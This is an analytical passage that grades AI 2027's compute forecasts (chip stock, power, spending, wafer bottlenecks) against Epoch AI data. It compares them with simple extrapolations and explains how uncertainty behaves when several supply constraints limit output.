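| | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Forecast for 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at year's end (millions of H100-equivalents) | 18 | About 20 | 40 | About 53 on trend |
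| Growth in stock | 2.1-fold | About 3-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 |
| Computing power produced (millions of H100-equivalents) | 11 | About 13 | 25 | About 33 on trend |
| Data-centre power (gigawatts) | 15 | 21–30 | 29 | No precise figure |
| Spending (billions of dollars) | 400 | About 450 | 600 | About 770 on trend |

The trend figures for stock and production assume that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate You reported.

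Dean's forecast for the stock of computing power at the end of 2025 was about 10% below Epoch AI's count of chips sold. But Dean forecast "available" computing power, and Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating by then, which would make the forecast 13% to 50% too high. Anyone who checked the forecast against sales in January 2026 could also have judged it too high, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total that month of "more than 15 million", which was missing many sales from the last quarter of 2025.

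Sales are the better comparison, because Dean built his total from shipments. He also removed chips after about four years, which Epoch AI doesn't do. Adding up everything he thought the industry had produced gives a closer match, but for the wrong reasons:

| Millions of H100-equivalents | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 11 | 13 |
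| Total | 20 | 20 |

Dean started with about 2 million H100-equivalents too many and then forecast about 2 million too few for 2025. Part of the early gap exists because Epoch AI's data start in 2022 and leave out several chip designers until 2024. Those omissions probably don't explain the whole gap, since 2 million H100-equivalents would be over 6 million A100s, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only about 730,000 A100s and similar chips in 2022. The high starting point also explains how Dean came so close to the total while underestimating its growth.

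By mid-2026, the world's stock of AI chips had reached about 33 million H100-equivalents, if the 2.6-fold annual growth that Li found applies to Epoch AI's mid-2025 total of 12.6 million. Dean's figures imply about 27 million for the same date. On the current sales trend, the stock passed his end-of-2026 figure of 40 million in about September 2026.

**Chip performance.** Dean expected the average chip made in 2025 to do 1.22 times as much arithmetic per unit area of silicon as an H100. Epoch AI's sales figures for Nvidia's first three quarters give 1.23 if each Blackwell chip counts as two H100-sized dies and the deliberately slowed H20 is left out. So his 2025 production figure was too low mainly because the amount of silicon grew faster than he expected.

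**Power.** Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, twice the 15 gigawatts Dean forecast. The chips themselves account for 12 gigawatts of this. Epoch AI multiplies their rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses, while Dean allowed 1,000 watts for a 700-watt H100, a multiplier of about 1.4. With Dean's multiplier, Epoch AI's estimate would be 17 gigawatts, close to his forecast.

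However, Dean meant his figure to cover whole data centres, and 1.4 is roughly the ratio for a server alone. Adding 25% for cooling and losses gives 21 gigawatts, the low end of the range in the table. His power forecast was therefore 30% to 50% too low, even though his chip count was nearly right. For 2026, Epoch AI says only that AI was using "tens of gigawatts" by the middle of the year, which is too vague to test the forecast of 29.

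**Spending.** Bogaart and colleagues report that the largest data-centre operators spent $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and were on course to spend $770 billion that year. Their spending usually grows about 70% a year, which implies roughly $450 billion in 2025. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out smaller companies, so they match Dean's definition only loosely. His figures look about right for 2025 and too low for 2026.

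Dean predicted that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit chip production, and that logic wafers would not limit it until after 2027. He was right about 2025, when packaging was the scarcest input at the start of the year and memory was the scarcest at the end. But in January 2026, TSMC was already calling wafers the main bottleneck.

His estimate of wafer use was quite accurate. He assumed 28 working H100-sized chips per wafer, so the production he forecast for 2025 would take about 320,000 wafers, or 10% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm capacity if that capacity grew 15% a year from 2023. Epoch AI's component data give about 380,000 wafers and a share of 10% to 12%. But he wrongly concluded from this small share that wafers would stay plentiful.

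### The forecasters' own assessment

Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the people behind AI 2027, judged in February 2026 that compute growth was "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. Dean had forecast that a leading company would finish a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that month, but their best guess was that no one had done a training run much larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They were very unsure, because companies keep these figures secret.

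Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall AI progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of their 15 graded predictions concerned compute, so they averaged within each category first to stop compute from dominating the score. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. Hardware was thus one of the more accurate parts of AI 2027, but the scenario still overestimated the pace of AI progress. They say that most of their uncertainty about timelines comes from not knowing how capable an AI system a given amount of compute can produce.

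### Would a simple extrapolation have done as well?

Dean's own estimates show the stock growing from 4 million H100-equivalents to 8.5 million during 2024, or 2.1-fold. A forecaster could have repeated that growth rate without studying packaging or memory at all. The table compares this forecast with Dean's and with two extrapolations from Epoch AI's data:

| Millions of H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
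|---|---|---|
| Dean's supply-chain forecast | 18 | 40 |
| Dean's 2024 growth in stock, continued | 18 | 38 |
| Epoch AI's growth in sales during 2024, continued | 21 | 59 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 growth in stock, continued | 30 | 132 |
| Outcome | About 20 | About 53 on trend |

Modelling the supply chain did not noticeably improve the total. It barely changed the 2025 forecast and changed the 2026 forecast by about 5%. An extrapolation of quarterly sales would have come about as close, although nobody could have made this exact extrapolation in April 2025 because Epoch AI published the data later.

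Other forecasters got similar results from growth trends. The research institute RAND projected that AI data centres might need 68 gigawatts by 2027 if chip supply kept growing exponentially, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Dean's more detailed model gave 62 gigawatts.

But a simple trend can fail badly, as the last extrapolation in the table shows. In Epoch AI's data, the stock grew 4.4-fold in 2024, from a small base. Continuing that rate would have given a 2026 total more than twice the likely one. A forecaster could have seen from evidence about factory capacity that such growth was impossible. Dean's model also correctly identified the scarce components of 2025, which no extrapolation of the total could have done.

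One comparison isn't enough to show which method is better. The two forecasts that start from Dean's figures differ by 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's count could easily be wrong by more than that. The 2025 and 2026 results aren't independent tests either, because the 2026 total includes every chip sold in 2025. The methods differ more in later years. For the end of 2027, Dean forecast 100 million and the simple extrapolation gives 82 million. After that, Dean expected wafer shortages to slow production, while the extrapolation would continue the same trend. A better test would use many forecasts from different groups, including forecasts that never became famous.

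### Uncertainty with several constraints

Dean gave single figures without a range. If a forecaster adds a range by calculating output from the average supply of each component and putting an error margin around the result, the central forecast will usually be too high, because the scarcest component limits output.

Suppose packaging capacity will be enough for either 8 million or 12 million chips next year, with equal probability. The same is true of memory, and the two are independent. Each averages 10 million, so a calculation from the averages gives 10 million chips. But there are four equally likely cases:

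| Packaging allows (millions) | Memory allows (millions) | Chips made (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Average: 10** | **Average: 10** | **Average: 9** |

Average output is 9 million, 10% less than the calculation from averages. With a third component of the same kind it would be 8.5 million. If packaging and memory always rose and fell together, it would be 10 million again, so the forecaster also has to estimate how closely the supplies are related. For two supplies that follow normal distributions with the same average *μ*, the same standard deviation *σ* and a correlation of *ρ*, the result is:

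**average output = μ − σ × √((1 − ρ) ÷ π)**

If each component's supply averages 10 million with a standard deviation of 2 million, output averages 8.9 million when the supplies are independent and 9.2 million when their correlation is 0.5. The gap is largest when the components are about equally scarce, as packaging and memory were in Dean's forecast, and disappears when the same component is always the scarcest.

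Averages can also hide the value of extra capacity. In the example, suppose TSMC adds packaging for another 2 million chips, so that packaging allows either 10 million or 14 million. Average output rises from 9 million to 9.5 million, because packaging would sometimes have been the limit. A calculation from averages shows no benefit, because memory still allows only 10 million on average.

The practical solution is to run the model thousands of times. In each run, the computer draws a value for every input, finds the scarcest component and records the output. It must draw only one value per run for anything that affects several components, such as demand for AI or a delay at a shared supplier. The forecaster can then report the median, the range and how often each component limited output.

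Uncertain growth rates have the opposite effect on the average. If sales are equally likely to grow 1.5-fold or 3.5-fold a year for two years, they will end up 2.25 or 12.25 times as high, an average of 7.25. Compounding the average rate of 2.5 gives only 6.25. A long-range model can therefore contain both errors, and they may partly cancel.

### Errors a reviewer can look for

Several common mistakes leave signs in a forecast's numbers:

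- **Extrapolating the 2023 surge.** The growth rate drops sharply when the reviewer removes the first year of data. Using Epoch AI's older rate of 3.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold would make a two-year sales forecast about 74% too high.

- **Treating announced data centres as built.** Planned capacity jumps far above what is operating, or the sites need more chips than factories can make. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists OpenAI's Stargate project as on course for more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026. Dean made a similar mistake with xAI. He turned the company's announced $30 billion of server spending into 1.3 million additional H100-equivalents in 2025, which would have given it about 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that xAI was using 600,000 to 700,000 at the end of the year. Europe 2031 assumes that most announced European projects will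 go ahead, taking the continent from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 21 in 2031, but warns that some may not.

- **Holding prices fixed.** The number of chips rises exactly in line with spending, even during a shortage. If chip prices rise 30% and the forecaster uses the old price, the forecast will be 30% too high. The same problem can affect historical data. Epoch AI's public table values every H100 at $25,000 from 2022 to 2025, so its cost totals can't show whether prices changed.

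- **Ignoring reallocation from other buyers.** AI's share of wafers or memory stays constant, so chip production grows only as fast as total capacity. This makes the forecast too low. If wafer capacity grows 15% and AI's share rises from 10% to 15%, the supply for AI chips grows by 73%. The opposite mistake is to let every company gain share at once, which shows up as shares that add up to more than 100%.

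- **Counting one analyst's estimate several times.** Several sources give the same unusual figure, or agree much more closely than their error margins would suggest. This doesn't push the forecast in a particular direction, but it makes the range too narrow. Three independent estimates, each with a typical error of 30%, have an average with an error of about 17%. If all three come from the same analyst, the error is still 30%. The AI 2027 comparison has a mild version of this problem, because Dean took his trend in chip performance from Epoch AI, whose data now serve to check his forecast.
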